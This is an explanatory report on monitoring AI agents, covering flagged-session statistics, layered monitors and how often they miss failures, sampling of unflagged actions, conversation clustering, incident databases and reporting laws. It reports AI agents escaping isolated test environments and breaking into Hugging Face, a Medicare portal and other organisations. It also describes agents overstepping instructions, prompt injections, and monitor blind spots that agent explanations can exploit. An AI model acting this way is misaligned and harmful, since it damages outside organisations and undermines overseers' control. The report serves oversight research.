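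Anthropic also compared real manual-approval and auto-mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions.

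These percentages don't show how common such harm is in either mode, because they leave out every session that raised no flag. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, 63 of each were seriously harmful, and the safety systems flagged all of those:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Seriously harmful sessions | 63 | 63 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
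| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Harmful share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.063% |

In this example, the modes would be equally safe, and the difference would arise only because the monitor flagged more harmless auto-mode sessions. That could happen if, for instance, longer sessions contained more suspicious-looking activity. The selection could also have the opposite effect and hide part of auto mode's advantage.

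Users also chose which mode to work in. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and verifies each step by hand. If many people do the same, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm. Auto mode may be safer, but to establish that, Anthropic would need to grade random samples of all sessions, matched by type of work.

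OpenAI's figures for its reviewing agent in Codex raise similar questions. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three categories of attack. The rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2% when they added categories such as destructive deletion, though the researchers considered many of the additional misses too minor to block.

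The reviewing agent approved 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved. Some of its denials of the other 0.9% may have been correct rather than false alarms, because users approve nearly everything. Trębacz and colleagues also found during testing that the agent could be misled. They warn against treating it as a security guarantee or as protection against a model that hides its intentions.

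### Watching whole sessions

A monitor that checks one action at a time can miss harm that builds up over many actions. Opening a customer record may be part of answering a question, but an agent that opens 400 in an hour is probably doing something else, even though each step looks the same.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work alone for long periods. Staff using the model internally saw unwanted behaviour that earlier tests had not revealed, and the company paused access. Before restoring access, OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole session. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

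OpenAI tested the new safeguards on a small set of situations where the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt people less.

Where a monitor runs matters as much as how well it works. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not been running its monitors for misaligned behaviour on those tests, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI*.

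OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out a broader system that August. Monitoring became compulsory for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that gave tools to models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. For the newer Astra, it covered any use with tools. By October, in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the system had four automated layers before the human response:

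| Layer | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity |
| Reviewing model | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use |
| Investigating agent | The full record of the agent's work, with the option of running code to check evidence |
| Automated investigation | For sensitive work, the agent's record compared with network logs and other data |

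The early layers use less compute than the later ones. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI accepts extra false alarms from the probes so that they catch as much as possible, and it also passes on a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. Internal Codex use and the most advanced training runs skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model.

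Catching as much as possible in the early layers is sensible, because a later layer can't recover what an earlier one drops. If each of four layers passed on 95% of the real failures it received, about 81% would reach a person. If that person caught half of those, the whole system would catch about 41%.

When the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule suits tired or uncertain people, because their doubt leads to a pause instead of an approval. It is practical only if such alerts are rare, and OpenAI's August account gives neither their number nor the false alarm rate.

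OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face activity with the new monitors running. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents' escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but testing on a known incident is fairly easy because the designers knew what had gone wrong. Diario TI reports that nobody has published an independent validation.

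An incident in September was a better test because it was unplanned. During training, a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged the connection within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. One success isn't enough to estimate how often the monitors catch such incidents.

### Paying for records, computing and staff

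Srikumar and Nguyen argue that companies are deploying agents faster than anyone is building ways to monitor them. Their example is a bank whose agents check new customers' identities and credit histories. Recording every model call, reasoning step and tool use would produce more data than the bank could practically keep and process. Some of the records would also belong to other companies that don't share them.

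Analysing the records takes computing power as well. OpenAI estimated that its August system used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. If the invented company spends $50,000 a day running its agents, a monitor with that overhead would cost $10,000 a day, nearly as much as the company's 20 reviewers.

Overhead needn't stay that high. Srikumar and Nguyen describe how Anthropic cut the overhead of a different set of classifiers, which look for policy violations in a model's output, from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and reserving more intensive analysis for the small share that looked risky. Auto mode uses the same approach. Its first stage wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions, so the slower second stage examines only about 1 action in 12, and it reduces false alarms to 0.4%. But the second stage also raises the share of real oversteps missed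 from 6.6% to 17%.

Reducing the staff needed is harder. When software flags a possible compliance violation at the bank, someone has to decide whether the agent made a defensible judgement or discriminated against the customer. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that this takes knowledge of banking as well as skill at sorting alerts.

They recommend that companies monitor most heavily where failures would do the most damage, instead of basing the amount of monitoring on engineering budgets. An agent that summarises meetings needs less scrutiny than one that checks loan applications. This is good advice, but deciding which agents need little monitoring assumes that people can predict failures, and they criticise restrictions on what agents can do for making the same assumption. Even the agents judged least risky should therefore get some monitoring.

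### When the monitor makes the agent's mistakes

The agent and its monitor are often similar models, sometimes from the same developer, so they may make the same mistakes. At launch, auto mode used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the actions of other Claude models.

Anthropic's account of the classifier's misses suggests that the classifier can repeat the agent's mistakes. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier recognised the danger, such as a deletion, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user, for example, had said "clean up the PR", which doesn't mention overwriting the project's history. The agent presumably read the request the same way, since it tried to overwrite the history. But such requests are ambiguous, and a person or an unrelated model might misread them too. Anthropic doesn't measure whether the agent and the classifier err together more often than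 they would by chance.

If the agent's and monitor's errors do overlap, a better agent can make the monitor look worse. Suppose 20 of the invented company's 100 daily harmful actions happen because the agent misreads what it has permission to do, and the monitor catches only 10 of those because it makes the same mistake. It catches 79 of the other 80, so its overall catch rate is 89%. An update to the agent then prevents 60 of those other 80. The monitor now catches about 30 of the remaining 40, so its catch rate falls to 75%, even though it misses about as many harmful actions as before (11 a day before the update and 10 or 11 after).

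One way to reduce the overlap is to give the monitor different information. Auto mode's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it that a bad action is fine. It also doesn't see the web pages and files the agent has read, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. When Anthropic included this material, the classifier did worse at spotting actions that went beyond the user's request. But without it, the classifier can't always tell whether the agent looked up a detail or made it up.

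A second monitor can read the agent's reasoning. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as complementary to monitoring actions, because an action may look harmless when the reasoning behind it reveals a bad intention, and the reverse can also happen. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, supports monitoring written reasoning. But the researchers caution that this method, like every other known one, misses some misbehaviour, and that future changes in how developers build models could make it less informative.

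The invented company can test whether a second monitor is worth paying for. Suppose two monitors each miss 11 of 100 seeded failures. If their errors are unrelated, they should both miss only about one, so together they would catch about 99. If they miss the same eight, together they catch 92, only three more than the 89 the first catches alone. A monitor from a different developer may overlap less, but the company should still measure the overlap, since different developers' models may learn from much the same text.

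### Who checks the monitor?

Monitors are easier to test with seeded failures than people are, because software can examine 1,000 test cases without using any reviewing time. With 1,000 varied cases, the margin of error on a catch rate of 89% is about two percentage points. Inventing that many realistic failures is harder. If the company uses the monitor's own model to write them, the test cases may omit kinds of failure that the model doesn't recognise.

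The company should repeat the test whenever it updates the monitor or the agent, since either change can alter which failures get through. A day without alerts can mean that nothing went wrong or that the monitor is broken, so the company also needs to test the whole path from detection to response. Planting a harmless failure every few hours would show whether the monitor is running, whether the alert arrives and how long a person takes to open it.

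OpenAI checks its own monitors with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current activity, and has testers try to defeat them. The methods are sensible, but the company decides which failures count and which results to publish. Apollo's work on auto mode included more independent testing, because outsiders wrote the final test and kept it from the developer.

Shared tests could make outside checks easier. OpenAI has released data and code for measuring how well a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing, and other developers can use them on their own models. Some of the tests depend on private data, so outsiders can't repeat them all. A public test also becomes less useful as developers tune their systems to it. It can't cover a failure specific to one company, such as an agent that deletes genuine complaints, so the invented company would still have to write that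 test itself.

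## Sampling the activity that raised no alarm

Even a test the company writes itself covers only failures that somebody thought of. Other failures may get past the monitor without raising an alert, so people have to read some of the actions it let through to find them.

Anthropic found gaps in its own safety classifiers by looking beyond what they had flagged. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) had a Claude model score 500,000 random conversations with the Claude chatbot from 1 to 5 for how concerning each was. They grouped similar conversations and compared the scores with the classifiers' flags. The scores and flags mostly agreed, but the classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. In a group of "unconstrained" role-play conversations on sensitive themes, the classifiers flagged only 31%.

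For this comparison, the researchers treated the model's scores as correct. The scores correlated well with people's ratings in a check of 200 conversations (0.84), but anything that both the model and the classifiers miss would stay hidden. People therefore still need to read part of the sample.

### The chance of finding a missed failure

Suppose a share p of the unflagged actions are harmful and reviewers catch a share h of the harmful ones they see. Each randomly chosen action then has a probability ph of leading to a detected failure. The chance of detecting at least one failure in n actions is

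1 − (1 − ph)^n

At the invented company, a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate produces 10,088 alerts a day. The 20 reviewers can do 14,400 reviews a day, which leaves 4,312 for sampling unflagged actions. The monitor misses 11 of the day's 100 harmful actions, so about 1 in 90,000 of the 989,912 unflagged actions is harmful. The chance that the sample includes at least one harmful action is about 5% in a day and 76% over 30 days. If reviewers recognize half of the harmful actions they review, the chance of detecting at least one over 30 days is about 51%.

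Reviewers may catch fewer than half of the failures in this queue, because failures are far rarer here than among alerts and people may miss them for the same reasons the monitor did. In Anthropic's test, people blocked only 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier had missed. At that rate, the company's chance of detecting a failure in 30 days would be about 7%. Mixing the sample into the alert queue without labels might keep reviewers more attentive, but they would have to work without seeing the monitor's reasons for flagging an action.

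Reviewing the sample takes about 36 hours of work a day and costs $3,234, but would prevent only about $120 in losses even if every catch came in time. The company is paying mainly for information about its monitor, including some warning of a sudden change. If a faulty update let 300 harmful actions a day past the monitor, reviewers with a 50% catch rate would have a 48% chance of detecting at least one on the first day.

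### What a clean sample rules out

Often the reviewers will find nothing, and the company then needs to know how many failures there could still be. The usual answer is the highest prevalence that would leave a 5% chance of a clean sample. For a reviewer who catches everything, that is the value of p for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3 ÷ n. This is the "rule of three", which gave the upper limit for erased client records earlier. Reviewers who miss some failures see a prevalence of ph instead of p, so the limit becomes

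p = 3 ÷ (nh)

In 30 days the company's reviewers read 129,360 unflagged actions. The catch rate makes a large difference to what a clean month would mean:

| Catch rate | Chance of detecting a failure in 30 days | Most missed failures per day consistent with finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 76% | 23 |
| 50% | 51% | 46 |
| 5% | 7% | 459 |

If reviewers catch half of the failures they see, a month in which they find none is compatible with as many as 46 missed failures a day, more than four times the true number. If the monitor flags 89 harmful actions a day, it could then be catching as little as 66% of all harmful actions. To lower the limit on missed failures to 11 a day, reviewers would need to complete about 540,000 reviews without finding a failure, which would take 125 days. By then the company would probably have updated the agents or the monitor, so the early reviews would apply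 to a system it no longer runs.

Small samples in which no errors were found are common in research on AI use. For *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had to separate messages that people typed from messages that a model generated. It checked 100 random messages labelled as human-typed and found no obvious mistakes. By the rule of three, up to about 3% of such labels could still be wrong, or nearly 4% if the checker would notice only 80% of errors. That is good enough for estimating average time savings, but a sample of 100 would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 actions.

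### Choosing which cases to read

A simple random sample gives every unflagged action the same chance of review. Dividing the share of sampled actions in which reviewers find a failure by their catch rate gives an unbiased estimate of how common failures are among unflagged actions. The estimate is right on average, though it may be too high or too low in a given month. The method assumes that the company has measured the catch rate and confirms each suspected failure. But reviewers spend most of their time on actions that could do hardly any harm.

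Stratified sampling divides the actions into groups and draws a random sample from each. Suppose 50,000 of the unflagged actions each day send money or customer data outside the company, and these include 8 of the 11 harmful ones. A simple random sample would include only about 218 of them a day. The company could instead review 3,312 of these riskier actions and 1,000 of the others. With a 50% catch rate, a typical 30 days would look like this:

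| | Money or data leaving | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged actions | 1,500,000 | 28,197,360 |
| Actions reviewed | 99,360 | 30,000 |
| Actions each review stands for | about 15 | about 940 |
| Failures detected | 8 | 0 |
| Estimated failures | about 242 | 0 |

The estimate for each group is

(actions in the group ÷ actions reviewed) × failures detected ÷ catch rate

Adding the groups gives 242 failures in 30 days, or about 8 a day. Without the weights, the 8 failures detected in 129,360 reviews would give an estimate of 122 a day, because the sample deliberately over-represents risky actions.

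The weighted estimate is slightly low in most months, because reviewers rarely detect anything in the second group. In about one month in 20 they detect a failure there, and that one case adds 63 failures a day to the estimate. The method is unbiased only because these rare, large overestimates offset the small underestimates in other months.

To reduce such errors, the company has to review more of the dull group. The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out how to split reviews between groups to get the most precise estimate of the total. The number of reviews in each group should be proportional to N × √(p(1 − p)), where N is the number of actions in the group and p is the prevalence of failures there. For this company, that means reviewing about 1,180 risky actions and 3,132 dull ones a day. The company would have to guess the prevalences at first and revise them as results came in.

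| Design | Failures detected in 30 days, on average | Typical error in the estimate of 11 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 0.7 | 13 |
| Stratified, mostly risky actions | 8 | 14 |
| Stratified, Neyman's split | 3 | 9 |

A sample concentrated on risky actions detects 11 times as many failures as a simple random sample but estimates their total number no better. A company therefore has to decide whether it wants to find failures or estimate how many there are. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) makes the same distinction for tests before release. It studies which prompts deserve more attempts after a first, shallow round of testing has found no failures, and leaves aside estimating failure rates.

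Risk-weighted sampling gives actions that look riskier a higher chance of selection. An action just below the monitor's alert threshold might have a 1 in 20 chance of review, and one that looks harmless a 1 in 1,000 chance. Each detected failure then counts as 20 or 1,000 failures, again divided by the catch rate. The estimate is unbiased as long as every action has some chance of selection and the company records that chance. If reviewers instead read the 4,312 most suspicious unflagged actions, they may find more failures, but no weighting can recover the total number of failures, because the other actions had no chance of selection.

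A risk score produced by the monitor has the same blind spots as the monitor. The monitor may give its lowest score to an agent that deletes a genuine complaint as spam, and that failure would then have the lowest chance of review. Selecting part of the sample at random, regardless of score, is a sensible precaution.

The results also depend on whether the company samples actions or whole sessions. If it picks an action at random and reads the session around it, a session with 500 actions is 100 times as likely to come up as one with 5. Tamkin and colleagues used both approaches in different analyses, and noted that sampling individual replies gives longer conversations more weight. To estimate the share of sessions that go wrong, the company should sample sessions directly or divide each session's weight by its number of actions.

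Developers testing a model can also make failures more common in their samples. The method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) draws answers from a second model that is more likely to misbehave, then weights each answer by how likely the original model would have been to give it. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do without a second model by shifting effort towards partly written answers that seem likely to end in failure. Both methods need far fewer samples than repeatedly asking the original model. But they estimate how a model responds to prompts that testers choose, so the company can't use them to find out what its agents did to real customers yesterday.

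### Grouping conversations without reading them

Some problems are invisible to anyone who reads one case at a time, however well the company chooses the cases. Anthropic built Clio, which it renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026, to find patterns across very large numbers of conversations without people reading them.

Clio starts with a random sample of conversations. A small model reads each one and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups conversations whose answers are similar. A larger model reads 50 summaries from each group, along with 50 from just outside it for contrast, and writes a title and a two-sentence description. Clio then arranges the groups into a hierarchy that an analyst can explore, with broad subjects such as writing at the top and narrower ones below.

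This costs much less than human review. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost about $49 at 2024 prices. If the records of the invented company's actions were about as long as those conversations, processing all 1,000,000 would cost less than $500 a day, compared with $10,800 for the 20 reviewers.

In one case, Clio revealed a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a reviewer reading a random sample would have passed every one of them. Staff investigated the accounts, found that they were working together and removed them.

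To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages with known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right one of 20 categories, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful topics, its accuracy was 84%. The researchers think the lower score was partly because Claude was evasive about such material, both when it wrote the test conversations and when it summarised them. People also checked 200 summaries of real conversations and found 96% accurate. Most errors were in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests.

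### What privacy protection hides

Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The model leaves private details out of each summary, then out of each group's description. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts, though Tamkin and colleagues don't give the minimum. Another model then reads the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the original texts contained private information, but none of the group descriptions did. The rule of three applies to the number of descriptions, which was far smaller than the number of conversations. If groups averaged 100 conversations, there were about 50 descriptions, and up to 6% of such descriptions could still contain private information.

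Outside researchers doubt that the layers are enough. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial patient conversations they targeted. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but considers such an attack impractical against the real system. *Urania*, an alternative from Google Research (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), offers a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect the published results. It also skips small groups of conversations.

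Discarding small groups protects users' privacy, but it also hides rare failures. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and lets a few authorised staff trace results to individual accounts.

Even without a minimum size, a rare failure can go unnoticed in a large group. Suppose the invented company's tool puts 5,000 ordinary refunds in one group, along with three that an agent paid twice. There is about a 3% chance that any of those three is among the 50 summaries used to write the group's description. The company would see a group called something like "process customer refunds" and have no reason to open it. Grouping is therefore a good way to notice new or coordinated activity, but people still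 need to read individual cases to find scattered failures.

### Opening usage data to outside researchers

Companies usually decide which questions to ask about their own data. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic let three outside teams, from Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, ask their own. Each team wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations or coding sessions from April and May 2026, and received only group-level descriptions and counts.

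The Stanford group reported that over half of the conversations involved people delegating consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, people directed the work with Claude in a supporting role, and they usually reworked its output instead of copying it. That seems more careful than how people answer permission prompts. But Claude made these judgements from the conversations, which don't include everything people did with the output afterwards.

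The wording of a question can distort the results, and such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked there gave misleading results for Claude's users, who use it for different kinds of work. Anthropic withheld all the results of one Oxford question because it suspected the wording had produced misleading descriptions.

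Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against using the size of a group of conversations to measure how common a harm is. Two runs on the same data produce different groups. Asking what went wrong in each conversation will produce an answer even when nothing did, and the instructions for naming groups favour descriptions of harm. To measure prevalence, Anthropic recommends fixed categories, including one for "nothing notable".

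Fixed categories still can't measure very rare failures unless the labels are extremely accurate. If Claude wrongly marked 1% of ordinary conversations as failures, the measured rate would be about 1% even if the true rate were 1 in 10,000. For an earlier study of nearly 4.5 million conversations, Anthropic refined its definitions until Claude and human raters agreed more than 80% of the time. That level of agreement may be adequate for describing common uses, but it is far too low for counting rare failures.

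The pilot's safeguards also limit what outsiders can learn about rare failures. Anthropic removed or edited less than 5% of the material in each study, mostly descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed, although they linked one group to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially. If the minimum were 50, a failure that occurred in 1 of every 10,000 conversations would appear about 25 times in a study of this size, too few for the researchers to see it.

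METR has since gained much closer access to Anthropic. In October 2026, CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees could use internal systems much as the company's own risk assessors do. They can publish findings about risks and incidents without Anthropic's approval, subject to narrow redactions that they can challenge in public. But customer data remains off limits, so METR still can't check a random sample of customers' conversations for problems the monitors missed.

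## Learning of failures from incident reports

Customers can notice some of the problems that monitors and evaluators miss. When an agent at the invented company sends a customer's address to a stranger, the log shows an ordinary sent message. If the stranger turns up at the customer's door, the company won't find out unless somebody reports it. Some victims never use the system. For example, police may arrest someone because of a false facial recognition match, and the software's records will show only a match.

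Reports can also reveal a pattern that no single company could see. Suppose a model has a fault that causes harm once in every 100 million actions. The invented company would see it about once every 100 days and might well dismiss it as a fluke. Across 200 companies of the same size, the fault would cause harm about twice a day, but nobody would know that until someone collected the cases from all of them.

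### Where the collections get their cases

The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project that deliberately defines "incident" broadly. Its examples range from a self-driving car killing a pedestrian to a trading algorithm causing a market crash. Most of the material comes from the press. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports about the same event under one incident number. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents that the database added from May to July 2026, which brought the numbering to 1618.

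Scams and impersonation made up 27 of the 148 cases, and political influence operations 25. Only 11 were in the group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and several of those involved criminals using AI rather than an agent failing its owner. Another 19 concerned errors in legal and other formal records, and these show why it helps to collect cases. A judge who finds an invented citation in a filing sees one lawyer's mistake, but the database has reports of similar mistakes in several American lawsuits, an Indian tribunal and a South African government paper.

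The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, relies more on software. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor then picks out the events in which AI caused harm (incidents) or could have done so (hazards), and sorts them by country, industry, severity and other criteria. Software writes at least some of the summaries. The entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated 1 September, although the breaches took place between April and July, so a chart of entries by date would show them too late.

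MIT's incident tracker uses a language model to classify every incident in the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk, level of risk under the EU AI Act and severity across 13 categories of harm. It adds no new cases, so agreement between the tracker and the database is no evidence that either is complete. According to MIT's overview, people caused about half of the incidents intentionally, and the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos.

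### What a count mixes together

The number of reported cases depends on four things:

reported cases = uses × failure rate × share of failures noticed × share of noticed failures reported

Only the second measures how reliable a system is. Here is an assumed product over two years:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 100 million | 300 million |
| Failure rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
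| Failures | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share noticed and reported | 1% | 2% |
| Reported cases | 10 | 30 |

Incident reports can triple while a product becomes twice as reliable, if its use grows enough. Booth (2026) notes in TIME that reports of AI incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. That growth could come from more use, more failures, more journalists covering the subject, or a mix of these.

An editor's curiosity can also affect the count. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, a country of about 1.6 million people. Atherton says that reports of fake election videos there led him to work backwards through local coverage that the foreign press had ignored. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The search was still useful because it suggests that many cases reported in other countries' local news may go unnoticed.

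Incidents also vary in size. The AI Incident Database counts a report that Discord's automated moderation wrongly banned more than 8,000 users as one incident, and it counts two Florida scams, in which someone used AI-made pictures of a family's missing dog to ask for vet's fees, as two. Some incidents are old by the time they enter the database. The latest batch includes a wrongful arrest from June 2021, and the database charts the gap between each incident and its first report.

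Percentages can also mislead. MIT found that the share of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, but a large rise in other incidents, such as deepfake scams, could lower that share without any system becoming more reliable. For example, if these failures went from 40 in 100 incidents to 60 in 300, their share would halve while their number grew by half.

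Researchers have tried to correct for press interest by measuring incidents as a share of all AI-related events in the news. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk about the OECD monitor, reports that this share has remained stable while the number of incidents has increased. This suggests that much of the growth reflects more news about AI in general. But the measure doesn't account for how much AI is used. If companies deploy ten times as many agents and newspapers print twice as many stories about AI, one can infer little from a stable share about how often agents fail.

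*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts press coverage into 14 themes and finds that some gain attention, some lose it and some come and go. A manager who used these counts to decide what to watch for would repeat the availability error on a larger scale. The reports are much more useful for identifying possible failures, since a manager can add a failure mode to the company's list from a single well-described case, regardless of how often it occurs.

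To calculate a failure rate, someone has to count the cases in which nothing went wrong. Operators of driverless cars can do this because they record the miles driven, and Anthropic could do it for its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's search of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about 1 in 23,500, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The search may have missed some, so the true rate could be higher.

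### How aviation persuades people to report

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976, with funding from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers send it around 100,000 reports a year about errors and hazards, including many that harmed nobody.

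The scheme gives people good reasons to report incidents. NASA has no power to punish anyone, and it removes identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA doesn't use the reports as evidence against the people who file them. It also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

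At least two analysts with aviation experience screen each ASRS report. They can phone the reporter for details before removing the name, and they alert the FAA or others in the industry if a hazard looks urgent. They then choose reports for fuller analysis and publish them in a searchable database. ASRS warns that even a large number of reports can't show how common a problem is, because people choose what to send in.

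AI has parts of such a system, but no scheme combines them. MITRE, an American non-profit, began collecting anonymised AI incidents from organisations in 2024, but it can't offer anyone immunity from a regulator. Immunity might also matter less in AI than in aviation. Pilots file reports partly to protect their licences, whereas someone who reviews refunds has no licence to lose and has more to fear from an employer who treats the failure as confidential or blames them for missing it. A scheme for AI would therefore have to protect people from their employers, and probably protect companies from some lawsuits.

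Another difficulty is that an AI agent can do harm with nobody watching, so there may be no one to write a report. The United crew, by contrast, knew that they had nearly hit a mountain. The ASRS analysts can also assume that pilots had similar training and know what a normal approach looks like. People who oversee AI agents have no comparable shared training, and what counts as normal differs between companies.

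### What the law requires

Some governments require reporting of the most serious AI failures. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, and California's SB 53 covers developers of the largest models.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations |
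| What they report | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk |
| Who receives the report | National market surveillance authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services |
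| Usual deadline | 15 days after becoming aware | 15 days after discovery |
| Urgent cases | 10 days for a death; 2 days for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Start date | See below | 1 January 2026 |

The duty to report serious incidents under Article 73 of the EU AI Act was due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In July the EU postponed the high-risk rules on which it depends, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until they apply, the duty has little practical effect. A separate article has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since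 August 2025.

Nearly everything that goes wrong at the invented company would fall outside both laws. An agent that handles refunds is probably not a high-risk system, and the company doesn't train large models. Neither law covers ordinary near misses, which make up much of what ASRS collects. EU data protection law might require the company to report a leaked address within 72 hours, but the company would report it as a data breach, and the authority might never learn that an AI agent was responsible.

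SB 53 sets a particularly high threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that broke into a company and copied its customer records would not normally qualify. The clause on deception is broader, but it excludes tests designed to provoke deception. The EU Act exempts most testing done before a system goes on the market.

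The public may not see much of what companies report. California keeps individual reports confidential, and its emergency services office will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Both laws start the reporting deadline when a company becomes aware of an incident, so neither limits how long it can take to notice one.

### How long detection took in 2026

Three cases from 2026 show how long it can take to notice a failure. In each, models in training or testing accessed outside systems without permission. The dates come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Anthropic's account and, for Australia, government documents that Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) gives the date Australia announced the breach.

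| | OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | OpenAI agent and the Medicare statistics portal | Anthropic's three breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 11–13 July | 19 June | Earliest in April |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | OpenAI, in a later review | Anthropic, in a later review |
| Developer knew | 20 July (9 days after it began) | By 12 August (54 days) | 24 July (12 to 16 weeks after the earliest) |
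| Affected organisation knew | By 16 July | 11 September (84 days) | From 27 July, when Anthropic notified them |
| Public knew | Of the intrusion, 16 July; of OpenAI's role, 21 July | 24 September (97 days) | 30 July (13 to 17 weeks after the earliest) |

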